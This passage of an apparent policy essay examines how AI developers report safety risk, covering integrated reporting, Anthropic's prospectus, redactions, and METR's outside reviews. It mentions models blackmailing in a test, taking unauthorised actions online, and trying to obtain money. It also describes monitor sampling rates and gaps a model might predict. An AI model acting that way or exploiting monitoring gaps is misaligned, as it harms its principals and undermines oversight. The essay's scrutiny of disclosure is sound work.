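Many of these objections apply more to fixed tests than to fixed headings. Regulators or a standards body could therefore fix the question and the unit, and let developers change the test. For example, the question might be how much the model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, and the unit might be the percentage-point gain over novices with only the internet. Developers could then change the laboratory task as models improved.

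To keep the record continuous, a developer that replaced a written test would run both the new model and the previous one on the new test. Suppose the previous model scored 92% on an old virology test and the new model scores 95%, while on a harder test they score 40% and 61%. The old test suggests that progress has nearly stopped, but the harder one shows a gain of 21 points. If the developer published only the new model's 61%, a hurried reader might compare it with the earlier 92% and think the model had got worse. Some breaks in the record are unavoidable because, although re-running an old model on a written test is cheap, repeating a laboratory trial with new volunteers is expensive.

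An independent body could discourage tuning by keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly. To account for differences in effort, developers could report one score under common conditions and another from their own best attempt to draw out the model's abilities. The first would allow fairer comparisons between models, and the second would better indicate what a determined attacker could do.

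The form can limit boilerplate by having developers answer with a number, a date, a name or the word "none" wherever possible. If nothing had changed, the developer would write "no change since 1 September" instead of pasting in the old paragraph. If every available test for an ability had become too easy, it would have to say so, and a legislator would learn that the developer could no longer measure that ability.

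A few measures can stay fixed for years because they don't depend on how capable the models are. The number of days a developer takes to discover an incident like the Medicare breach, and then to tell the people affected, will mean the same thing in 2030 as it does now. Incident counts are harder to compare, so the form should also include the number and kind of runs the developer reviewed.

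## Integrated reporting and how its principles apply

A school can learn from a short standard report how risky a model is, but not how the developer's finances affect that risk. A company that has promised a supplier billions of dollars for computing power may find it harder to delay a release than you would expect from its safety framework. Companies can show such connections through *integrated reporting*, which combines strategy, governance, risk and performance in one concise account.

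### Origin and intended reader

A few companies, including the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, tried integrated reporting before there was a common guide, as the accounting book *Integrated Reporting* recounts. In 2010 investors, accountants, companies and campaign groups formed the International Integrated Reporting Council (IIRC) to write one. The council published *The International &lt;IR&gt; Framework* in December 2013 and revised it in January 2021. By then 2,500 organisations in over 70 countries were using it, according to IIRC (2021).

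An integrated report is mainly for shareholders and lenders. It should explain how the company creates, preserves or erodes value over the short, medium and long term. Employees, customers and legislators may find it useful too, but the company doesn't have to answer all their questions in it.

"Value" covers more than profit. The Framework describes six *capitals*, the resources that a company depends on and affects: money, equipment, knowledge, people's skills, relationships and nature. Suppose a developer cuts its testing short to release a model early, and revenue rises that quarter. If the model then helps thieves empty customers' bank accounts, the company loses trust. An integrated report should cover both the rise in revenue and the loss of trust.

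The 2021 revision put more emphasis on lost value and distinguished more clearly between outputs and outcomes, according to BDO's *Revisions to the International Reporting Framework* (2021). In AI safety, a new filter would be an output, and a developer can easily fill pages with outputs. A fall in the number of dangerous answers reaching users would be an outcome.

The IFRS Foundation, which oversees international accounting standards, took over the Framework in 2022 and still offers it for voluntary use. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) explains that the foundation's sustainability board drew on the Framework and other guides to write standards such as IFRS S1.

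### The seven principles

The Framework has seven guiding principles. IIRC's *International &lt;IR&gt; Framework 2013/2021 comparison* (2021) gives their old and new wording. The last column of the table applies each principle to AI safety.

| Principle | Meaning in the Framework | A demand on an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic focus and future orientation | Explain the company's strategy and how it affects value over time | Name the next capability threshold its models are likely to reach, the expected date, and the safeguard that must be ready first |
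| Connectivity of information | Show how the factors that affect value depend on one another | State what a three-month delay to the next model would cost, and how the company would pay for it |
| Stakeholder relationships | Explain how well the company understands and responds to the legitimate needs of the people it deals with | List the main outside objections since the last report and what the company changed in response |
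| Materiality | Report matters that substantively affect the company's ability to create value | Report any lapse in a safeguard against catastrophe, even if it cost the company nothing |
| Conciseness | Give enough context without burdening readers with less relevant information | Delete every sentence that could appear unchanged in a competitor's report |
| Reliability and completeness | Include all material matters, good and bad, in a balanced way and without material error | Print each earlier forecast of risk beside what happened |
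| Consistency and comparability | Use the same basis from year to year, and allow comparison with other companies | After redefining a threshold, judge the new model by both the old definition and the new one |

Developers would find some of these demands uncomfortable. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors it may discover some capabilities only after it has deployed a model, so a forecast date for the next threshold would be a guess. The forecast would still be worth publishing, because if a developer expected a capability in 2028 and its model had it in 2027, readers would know to trust the next forecast less.

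The demand under materiality goes further than the Framework requires. A lapse that causes no loss may not affect the company's value, and the Framework's special rule on extreme consequences applies only to risks fundamental to the company's own future.

### Connecting staff and release dates to risk

Connectivity adds the most to existing safety documents, because developers organise each document around one model or one danger. The Framework describes connections between past and future, between financial and other information, between numbers and words, and between the report and the company's other publications.

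Staffing is one reason a card about a single model can't do this job. Suppose a developer has 60 people testing for dangerous capabilities, and a full set of tests takes 600 person-weeks. If it releases a model every 15 weeks, the team can finish the tests in ten weeks and has five to spare. If competition pushes the company to release a model every six weeks, the team has only 360 person-weeks for each one, 60% of what it needs. The company must then hire 40 more testers, slow its releases or skip tests.

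Each system card might honestly describe the tests that took place, and each omission might have a reasonable explanation. Readers would see the pattern only if the company reported the number of testers, the work involved in a full set of tests and the planned release dates together. Anthropic's summaries for two models in September 2026 came out three weeks apart, so the question is a practical one. (Closely related models can share some tests, which would reduce the work.)

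The number of safety staff matters less if models do much of the testing. But the developer should then report how much of that testing human experts checked. Otherwise, a company could halve its safety staff and truthfully say that it had run more tests than ever.

Revenue can also affect safeguards. According to The New Republic, two business customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. A developer that depends so heavily on a few customers should disclose whether any of them can get a model with weaker filters, and who approves such exceptions. It could do this without naming the customers.

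### Anthropic's prospectus and its safety documents

The best place to test connectivity is the prospectus a company files before going public. OpenAI filed its draft confidentially (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), so the public can't compare it with the company's system cards. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

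The prospectus contains financial facts that a reader would struggle to find in a safety document. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, a competitor, up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms extending into 2029. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. At that rate, the payments to SpaceXAI would equal about 55% of revenue.

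Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could therefore strain its finances and make a default more likely. Holding back a new model for safety reasons can slow growth.

But Anthropic can afford to wait. On 30 June it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay the full SpaceXAI bill for three and a half years without any revenue, if it had no other costs. The share sale should bring in about $79.4 billion more. If the company rushed a release in 2026, a cash shortage would not explain it well, but fear of losing customers to a competitor might.

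Even the total of Anthropic's computing commitments is hard to establish. The Wall Street Journal put it at around $450 billion, in a passage Zvi quotes, and The New Republic put it at $475 billion. Zvi's own figure is roughly $800 billion, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives nearly $900 billion. These totals probably include different agreements. If the next risk report gave a dated total and the share that Anthropic must pay whatever happens, readers could better judge how much pressure the company is under.

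#### Dangers without probabilities

Risk factors, the section on what could hurt an investment, fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. SpaceX's fill 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share sales, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Warnings also help protect a company from shareholders who sue after losing money, so its lawyers have a reason to mention every risk they can.

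The prospectus and the safety documents cover largely the same risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and models that act against their developer's wishes. But Anthropic warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while its risk reports rate the danger from its own models as "low" or "very low". Both can be true, because the warning is about what AI might do and the ratings are about how likely Anthropic's current models are to do it. An investor who reads only the warning can't tell how likely a catastrophe is, and a customer who reads only the ratings may not realise how bad one would be.

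Zvi thought Anthropic had played down the danger in its prospectus, while CBS News and Boston 25 News put the warnings in headlines. People can read the same sentence so differently because "could" doesn't indicate how likely something is. Anthropic could fix much of this by putting the latest rating, with its date and range, next to each risk factor.

#### Warnings about things that have happened

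Anthropic's prospectus lists the risk that someone might inadvertently disable a safeguard such as a classifier, NDTV Profit reports. Two months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its biological classifiers had been off for its contractors for eleven months. An investor who read only the prospectus warning would not know that such a failure had already happened. Anthropic is more specific elsewhere in the prospectus, where it cites its recent cybersecurity incidents and describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool against roughly 30 targets in 2025. It should be as specific in the classifier warning and state how long the gap lasted, whom it affected and what the company has changed.

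#### A plan that would undo a rating

In February Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research "very low", partly because its model was far from able to do all the research itself. According to Zvi, the business plan in the prospectus is to reach the point where AI builds better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that research could then move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

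These statements are consistent because the rating concerned the models of the time. But if the business plan succeeded, one of the main reasons for the low rating would no longer hold. Readers need to know how close the company thinks it is to succeeding, and which safeguards it must have working before it goes further. Neither an investor nor a safety researcher would learn this from a rating of current risk and a separate warning about future risk.

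#### Promises to slow down

Anthropic's first safety framework committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Zvi finds a similar position in the prospectus, where Anthropic accepts outside evaluators whether or not other developers do, but would slow progress only along with the rest of the industry.

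On the day of the listing, however, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

Anthropic could keep both this promise and its framework's policy by holding back its own unsafe models, without slowing down in general. The difficult case is when a model looks unsafe and a competitor is about to release one just as strong. Anthropic's framework has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors", so the company treats rivals' behaviour as relevant. Investors and the public need to know whether Amodei's promise overrides the conditions in that appendix or is subject to them. A court might also want to know, since SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a developer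 manages catastrophic risk.

#### Who can overrule the safety trust

Anthropic's framework requires the company to get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust before it relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the industry's risk. Zvi concludes from the share structure in the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders collectively control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Someone who read only the framework might think the trust is a strong independent check.

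The power to overrule the trust may not extend to its approval of a risk report, and founders who care about safety might use their votes to protect the trust. But how strong the check is depends on information about shares that Anthropic discloses mainly to investors. Its safety framework should explain who can replace or override the trustees, and under what conditions.

### Conciseness and completeness

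A developer that followed all this advice would produce a longer document, which appears to conflict with the principle of conciseness. The Framework anticipates this conflict and tells companies to seek a balance. Under its definition, a complete report covers every *material* matter, so leaving out immaterial ones shortens the report without making it less complete.

The Framework also advises companies to avoid repetition by using cross-references, prefer plain words to jargon, remove boilerplate, and link to details that rarely change. Companies may consider cost when deciding how precisely to report a material matter, but can't use it to justify omitting the matter. Dividing safety disclosures between a short standard report and a technical document applies the same approach.

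This works only if the company judges materiality well. A company that wrongly considers a near miss immaterial can leave it out and still believe its report is complete. Outsiders would see a short, well-written document with no obvious gap. The problem is smaller for financial matters, because auditors check the accounts and an omitted debt tends to show up when it falls due, while an omitted near miss may never come to light.

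Boilerplate is the easier part to fix. Anthropic ends several of its warnings by saying that the event "could adversely affect our business". Lawyers may want that phrase in a prospectus, but it would add nothing to a safety report because it applies to almost any misfortune at almost any company.

### Partnership on AI's draft recommendations

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and campaign groups, published draft recommendations in July 2026 for covering AI in existing corporate reports. They are for any company that builds or uses AI, from a frontier laboratory to a bank. The draft has four parts, each with questions for the company to consider:

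- governance, including who on the board oversees AI and how AI outcomes affect executives' performance reviews
- strategy, including the share of revenue from high-risk uses and how the company weighs that revenue against the risks
- management of impacts, risks and opportunities, including what triggers the board's attention or public disclosure
- metrics and targets, including incident reports, audit results and the measures that executives themselves use

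The questions about pay and revenue apply the principle of connectivity. A reader who knew that a developer's executives earned a bonus for releasing a model by June would judge a hurried June system card differently.

Partnership on AI says companies should use whichever existing definition of materiality applies to them, financial or impact. It also notes that none of the leading standards, including IFRS S1 and the European ones, has a topic devoted to AI, so companies have to report on AI under the standards' general rules.

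The draft warns that "lengthy disclosures and unnecessary details can obscure material information". It even says companies should ignore a standard's requirement if the answer wouldn't be material. That is sensible for a bank with one customer-service chatbot, which shouldn't have to write pages under every heading. A frontier developer should have less freedom. If it decides its tests for sabotage were unimportant, it should have to write "not material" under that heading and give a one-line reason.

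The draft has no heading for catastrophic risk, so companies would have to rely on its general advice on severity, which is much like that in the European standards. That advice is sound, but the draft doesn't explain how to report a tiny chance of an enormous harm.

An annex matches eight kinds of report with six groups of readers, which don't include the general public. Safety researchers, regulators, insurers and business customers are primary readers of system cards, while investors are not. Investors are primary readers of SEC filings, which Partnership on AI thinks have limited use for safety researchers. Regulators and insurers are primary readers of both, so they are well placed to notice if a developer's prospectus contradicts its system cards. The developer should still compare the two before publication, because a customer or an investor may act on one of them before any outsider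 notices a contradiction.

### Evidence from South Africa

The best evidence on whether integrated reports help anyone comes from South Africa. Its corporate-governance code recommended them, and the Johannesburg stock exchange required listed companies to follow the code or explain why they hadn't.

*The economic consequences associated with integrated report quality* (Barth, Cahan and colleagues, 2017) studied large companies listed there. Nearly all of them published integrated reports, so the researchers compared good reports with bad ones, using the accounting firm EY's ratings for an annual award. Companies with better reports had shares that were easier to trade and a higher market value, which came with higher expected future cash flows. The researchers found no evidence that investors accepted a lower return from these companies, as one would expect them to if better information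 had made the shares seem less risky.

They also found that companies with better reports invested more efficiently, meaning their spending stayed closer to the level their circumstances would predict. One explanation is that managers make better decisions when they have to connect their plans with their resources. If so, a developer might benefit from working out how many testers its release schedule requires, even if few outsiders read the result.

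Well-run companies may be good at both investing and writing reports, though, and a correlation can't rule that out. The study's outcomes also matter mainly to shareholders. The study didn't measure whether companies with better reports had fewer accidents or did less harm to the public, so a legislator can't cite it as evidence that integrated reporting makes a dangerous industry safer.

### Investors or the public

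John Flower, an accounting scholar, argued in *The International Integrated Reporting Council: A story of failure* (2015) that the council had set out to promote sustainability and then abandoned it. In his view, the Framework is about value for investors, not for society, and a company doesn't have to report harm it does to outsiders unless the harm eventually affects the company. He blamed the accountants and multinational companies on the council, who had little interest in making businesses account for all the damage they do.

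Carol Adams, another accounting scholar, replied that integrated reporting could change how executives think. Executives who have to plan for the long term and consider people and nature as well as money might make decisions that are better for society. She also saw integrated reports as a supplement to sustainability reports, which would still cover a company's effects on others. Ian Thomson, in a separate commentary, agreed more with Flower and doubted that a report based on the business case for sustainability would do much to achieve sustainability.

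Adams has a point about ordinary harms to customers and workers, which often cost a company money in the end. Her reply is weaker for catastrophic misuse of AI. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to plan an attack and investigators never find out which model it was. The developer loses no revenue, faces no lawsuit and keeps its reputation, so the harm may never become material under the Framework. Zvi jokes that if Anthropic's technology kills everyone, its shares and its bonds will perform identically. The probability of that outcome therefore doesn't help an investor choose between the two, though it obviously matters to everyone else.

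The 2021 revision doesn't resolve Flower's objection either. Companies now have to give more attention to lost value, but they still decide what to include based on how it affects their own ability to create value.

For a safety disclosure written mainly for the public, materiality needs a different test, based on the decisions of people who might be harmed. The principle of stakeholder relationships also needs rewriting, because in an integrated report a company describes to investors how it gets on with everyone else. The company should use a safety report to answer those other people directly, by stating what a critic or customer objected to and what it did in response.

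The comparability principle needs a smaller change. Under the Framework, a report should allow comparison with other organisations only as far as it is material to the company's own ability to create value. That condition should be dropped, because a parent choosing between two chatbots needs the comparison whether or not it helps either company.

Conciseness and reliability can apply unchanged, since the public and investors both benefit from a short document that includes the bad news. Strategic focus is useful to the public if the strategy covers dangerous capabilities as well as products. Connectivity matters even more to the public than to investors, who can question executives on earnings calls and pay analysts to compare the filings. Most members of the public will see at most one document, so the developer has to make sure that the promises in its safety framework are consistent with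 its prospectus.

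## What may be withheld, and who checks the full version

Even when a developer's safety framework agrees with its prospectus, readers may be unable to check either, because much of the evidence isn't public. Some secrecy is sensible, since readers can judge how often a model would give out a recipe for a pathogen without seeing the recipe. But other secrets protect only the company, and the company usually decides which secrets are justified.

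SB 53 lets a developer redact a required document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the redacted text for five years.

Anthropic lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons to redact its risk reports, and allows for others. This list is broader than SB 53's because it covers any confidential business information and treats a contract with another company as a legal obligation. But Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists, while SB 53 lets a developer say less about a redaction if describing it would itself do harm.

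### What each reason protects

A developer should be able to say what harm publishing a passage would cause, and why a less exact statement wouldn't avoid it.

*Public safety* is the strongest reason to withhold something. The wording of a prompt that gets past a biological filter is dangerous to print, but a statement like "Testers found 12 prompts that worked, and we have since blocked all 12" would help an attacker very little. So a developer can almost always publish the number of failures and their severity, even if it has to hide how they happened.

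*Security* is harder, because even a general description of a defence can show where it is weak. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described how it monitors its own staff's use of its models. According to figures quoted by Zvi, one monitor reads 25% of the exchanges in which a common type of coding agent might do something with real consequences, while the company samples some other traffic at 0.2% or less. Anthropic conceded that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps. An exact list of them would help a misbehaving model or employee. Outsiders mostly need to know the overall coverage and how many planted attacks the monitors caught. They can also learn from an outside test that serious weaknesses exist, without learning where they are. A METR staff member attacked the system and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as the ones Anthropic already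 knew about.

*Trade secrets* are the easiest reason to abuse, since a competitor could learn something from almost any result. In its pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) removed commercially sensitive text only where it thought no public benefit justified the disclosure. SB 53 has no such balancing test, so a developer can redact a trade secret however badly the public needs it. Developers could often publish a range instead of an exact figure. For example, a company that won't say how much more computation it used for a new model than for the last one could say "less than five times as much", which would help a safety researcher more than a rival.

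*Privacy* rarely justifies leaving out a whole finding, because a developer can replace names with job titles or counts. *Legal duties* are a stronger reason to withhold when the law imposes them, as with export controls, than when the developer accepted them in a contract. For example, a developer could sign a confidentiality clause with a testing firm and later cite it to hide the firm's mistake. To prevent this, the developer should insist on an exception for safety reporting before it signs.

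Anthropic also redacted an incident in full from the August report. According to The Next Web, the company gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code before publication, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or over-redacted anything. The model's response ranked the redacted incident among the most informative about alignment and suggested publishing an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticism fair but left the incident out. A model's opinion of its maker's report is weak evidence, and the response began by declaring a conflict of interest. Still, a human reviewer with the full text could easily test the suggestion by trying to write the abstracted version.

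### Marked redactions and silent omissions

Readers know about that incident only because Anthropic marked the gap. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 report similarly has the entry "[Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights. Readers can see that an appendix is missing and roughly where it belonged, but not how long it was or which conclusion depended on it. A fuller label would include both, for example "Two pages on training methods removed; they support the rating for sabotage".

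If Anthropic had deleted the appendix and renumbered the rest, nobody outside the company would have known to ask about it. When a developer marks every omission, readers can count them, see which subjects have the most, and compare the total with the previous report's. If omissions are unmarked, readers can't tell whether the public version lacks one sentence or half the evidence.

Marks showing where text was withheld are useful only if they cover every omission, and someone with the full text has to confirm that they do. Zvi thought more highly of Anthropic after reading the August report, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which he had no way to check.

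A developer can also omit information without deleting anything. SB 53 asks for summaries, and a company that never writes a passage has no deletion to mark. A developer can even leave out a whole document. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, an online post, argues that the policy then in force required Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of some internal deployments, and that the company did not do so for Claude Mythos. If the analysis was due before Anthropic announced the model, outsiders couldn't have noticed that it was missing. Under the current policy, the 30 days start only when Anthropic decides that an internal model is risky enough to need an analysis, so the company controls the deadline.

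### Different versions for different readers

A fact that is too dangerous or valuable to publish may still be safe to show to a few people. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed a system in which the recipient depends on the type of information:

- **Development and deployment**, such as training methods and current training runs, would go only to government.
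- **Risks and harms**, including test results, incidents and near misses, would go to government, independent experts and other developers.
- **Safeguards**, including cases where they failed, would go to the same three groups.

An incident report would describe what the model did but leave out its architecture and training data. Other developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, which gives each company a reason to join. The general public wouldn't receive them, so the system would supplement published reports but couldn't replace them. Several of the paper's contributors worked at Google DeepMind, and the system would suit a large developer fairly well, since its competitors would never see its commercial secrets.

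Kolt and colleagues also recognized that the categories overlap. A new alignment method is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage, so a developer that wanted to keep it secret could classify it as development.

Parts of the proposal now exist, but they don't fit together as planned.

| Reader | What the reader can see |
|---|---|
| Public | Redacted risk reports and system cards |
| Anthropic's staff | The full risk report for at least 200 employees; a lightly redacted one for all with regular clearance |
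| Outside reviewers chosen by Anthropic | The full report, except where sharing would break the law or weaken the company's legal rights |
| California's emergency-services office | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports |
| The EU's AI Office | The full Model Report |

Kolt and colleagues expected government to see the most, but in California a private reviewer that cannot stop a release may see far more of a developer's evidence than the state does. Kolt and colleagues also wanted the receiving agency to be able to protect the material, understand it and act on it independently. Many public bodies would need years to reach that standard, which partly explains the gap. An agency that can't keep the most dangerous material secret shouldn't receive it, but an agency that receives only summaries will find it hard to develop the expertise it needs.

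Some government bodies already produce their own evidence. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Because the institute ran the test, it didn't have to wait for the developer to disclose the result.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

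The most detailed public record of an outsider checking a full version comes from METR's work with Anthropic, which began with the 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the redacted and unredacted drafts, an internal critique and sample data from its tests, and let METR interview key employees. METR also had Anthropic complete a checklist of the assumptions its argument relied on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report.

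METR judged the redactions by their scope, their stated reasons, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of its disagreements with the report. It confirmed that the public version marked each redaction where it occurred, and it found the redactions justified on balance. METR had asked for a summary of how Anthropic ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. In response, Anthropic stated in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, but it didn't publish the estimate. METR thought withholding it was appropriate, although the estimate was one of the few redactions it considered material to its assessment. When a redaction is both material and justified, readers have to rely on the reviewer.

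The review also improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but thought Anthropic was too confident that it would notice if the model reasoned about misaligned goals.

#### The section on automated research

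METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 section on automated research was more critical. The review officially began on 6 March, after the section was published, and METR delivered its final text on 27 April. Anthropic gave METR an unpublished supplement containing an internal review, some results from monitoring for signs of faster research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR also drew on its earlier review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, for which it had seen five passages withheld from the public.

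The automated-research section had no redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, above all the survey. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its supporting software, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%, so the survey could hardly support a rating of "very low".

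METR also found that Anthropic had told staff the survey was a main input for ruling a danger threshold in or out, and that a table in the survey referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five participants at first gave answers that implied more risk, and the company contacted them to clarify. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR learned this only from its correspondence with Anthropic. Readers of the public report could not have found the mistake, and a rule requiring redactions to be marked would not have exposed it.

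METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dangerously before it replaced every researcher. It found that the section did not adequately support its own conclusion, but agreed with that conclusion. By then METR had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

METR published both its original review and an updated one. In the update, METR dropped two objections because it expected Anthropic to correct the count and add the word "modest" to its description of the survey question. These corrections wouldn't fix the survey's main weakness, which METR recommended addressing by surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and adding an answer such as "less than 1%".

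Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove sensitive passages, but did neither. METR was allowed to say publicly that a review was under way, which made the veto harder to use because people would have asked what had happened to the review. METR still wants to end the general veto. Anthropic allowed such a critical review to appear, which is good evidence that this one was honest. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a reviewer found a current model unsafe just before a valuable release.

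METR had more freedom in its pilot study of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR, each company could decide which of its unpublished evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states near the top that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Every reviewer should include a statement like this so that readers know whether the redactions matter.

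#### No outside review in August

Anthropic published its August 2026 report without an external review. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one but had not, and Zvi thought it should at least do so next time. An outside reviewer could have said whether the fully redacted incident changed the case for a "low" rating.

Anthropic's policy didn't require a review, because it guarantees one only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important to the overall risk, so that someone with only the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". This is a good definition, close to the researcher test for materiality. Anthropic's chief executive, responsible scaling officer, board or trust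 can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, and employees who have read the full text can object if none of them does.

The other condition, that the model be highly capable, is too narrow, because a model meets it only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A review might not be mandatory even if a model could help a team build a new biological weapon and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence. It would make more sense to require a review whenever a report is significantly redacted, because that is when the public most needs someone else to read the full version.

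### The price of candour

Reviewers can judge only what a developer writes down or shows them, and a developer has reasons to limit both. When Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4, news outlets ran headlines saying that the model had "resorted to blackmail", which it had done in a test. Fortune (2025) asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from being as open. Anthropic went on to publish longer cards, but the headlines may have had more effect on companies that had not yet published such tests.

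Candour can also bring legal and political trouble. California's attorney general used OpenAI's own disclosure about disabled monitoring against it. When Casar's office (2026) wrote to Anthropic about its three break-ins, it also pressed the company on how one of its models had tried to obtain money and how close it came. These questions were reasonable, but they would have been harder to put to a company that had disclosed nothing.

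The easiest response is to be vague. "We identified and resolved a gap in certain safeguards" is true and hard to sue over, but customers learn almost nothing from it. A worse response, which Kolt and colleagues also feared, is to test less and so have less to disclose.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have a well-known argument that companies will disclose bad news anyway. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if buyers are suspicious enough, a seller can't gain by keeping quiet.

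Suppose five developers have filters that miss 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of dangerous requests, and no law requires them to publish these figures. If none of them does, customers will assume that each filter misses the average, 3%. The developers at 1% and 2% are better than that, so they publish. The average among the rest is now 4%, so the developer at 3% publishes too. That leaves an average of 4.5%, so the developer at 4% publishes as well. Only the worst developer has not published, and everyone can work out that its figure is 5%.

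The argument needs several assumptions, and AI developers strain most of them.

Developers will all publish only if doing so has no downside for them. Suppose the risk of lawsuits and bad headlines deters a developer as much as looking 1.2 percentage points worse would. The developers at 1% and 2% will still publish, which raises the average for the rest to 4%. The developer at 3% would then look only one point better by publishing, so it doesn't, and customers can't distinguish it from the one at 5%.

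Customers must also know that the developer has the figure. Suppose there are also five companies that never tested their filters, and their true average is 3%. The tested developers at 1%, 2% and 3% would publish, but the companies that didn't publish would average about 3.4%, so the developer at 4% would look better by staying silent. Customers couldn't tell the worst two developers from companies that hadn't run the test. A standard form on which developers without a result had to write "not tested" would make this harder, because a company that had run the test would have to lie to hide its result.

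Readers have to believe what companies publish, and one purpose of outside review and of SB 53's ban on misleading statements is to give them reason to. Readers also have to notice when a company publishes nothing and assume the worst. Many evidently don't, because SemiAnalysis found no published safety result for most of the Chinese models it examined, which would be hard to explain if customers were penalizing companies for not publishing.

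Finally, everyone has to agree which results are bad. A filter that misses fewer dangerous requests is better for almost everybody. But a high score for finding software flaws attracts customers and worries legislators, so neither group can be sure what a missing score means.

Anthropic's August report fits the first step of the theory. Zvi already suspected Anthropic of mistakes at least as bad as those it disclosed, so its candour raised his opinion of the company. If the theory held fully, competitors would then have felt pressure to publish their own lapses, but The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable about its safeguards. The process therefore appears to have stopped after one company, at least for that kind of failure.

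Legislators could revive candid reporting by reducing the risks it creates for companies. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing companies' names from some reports before sharing them with competitors and experts, though readers might guess the company from the details. They also propose a legal *safe harbour*, which would protect companies from liability arising from what they report. SB 53 protects reasonable, good-faith statements from being punished as misleading, but it doesn't stop a court from considering an honest disclosure in another case. Full immunity would go too far, because a company could injure people, report it the next day and owe them nothing. A narrower rule could reduce fines for developers that report a failure promptly and in full, let victims sue, and impose a heavier penalty if the state discovers the failure first.
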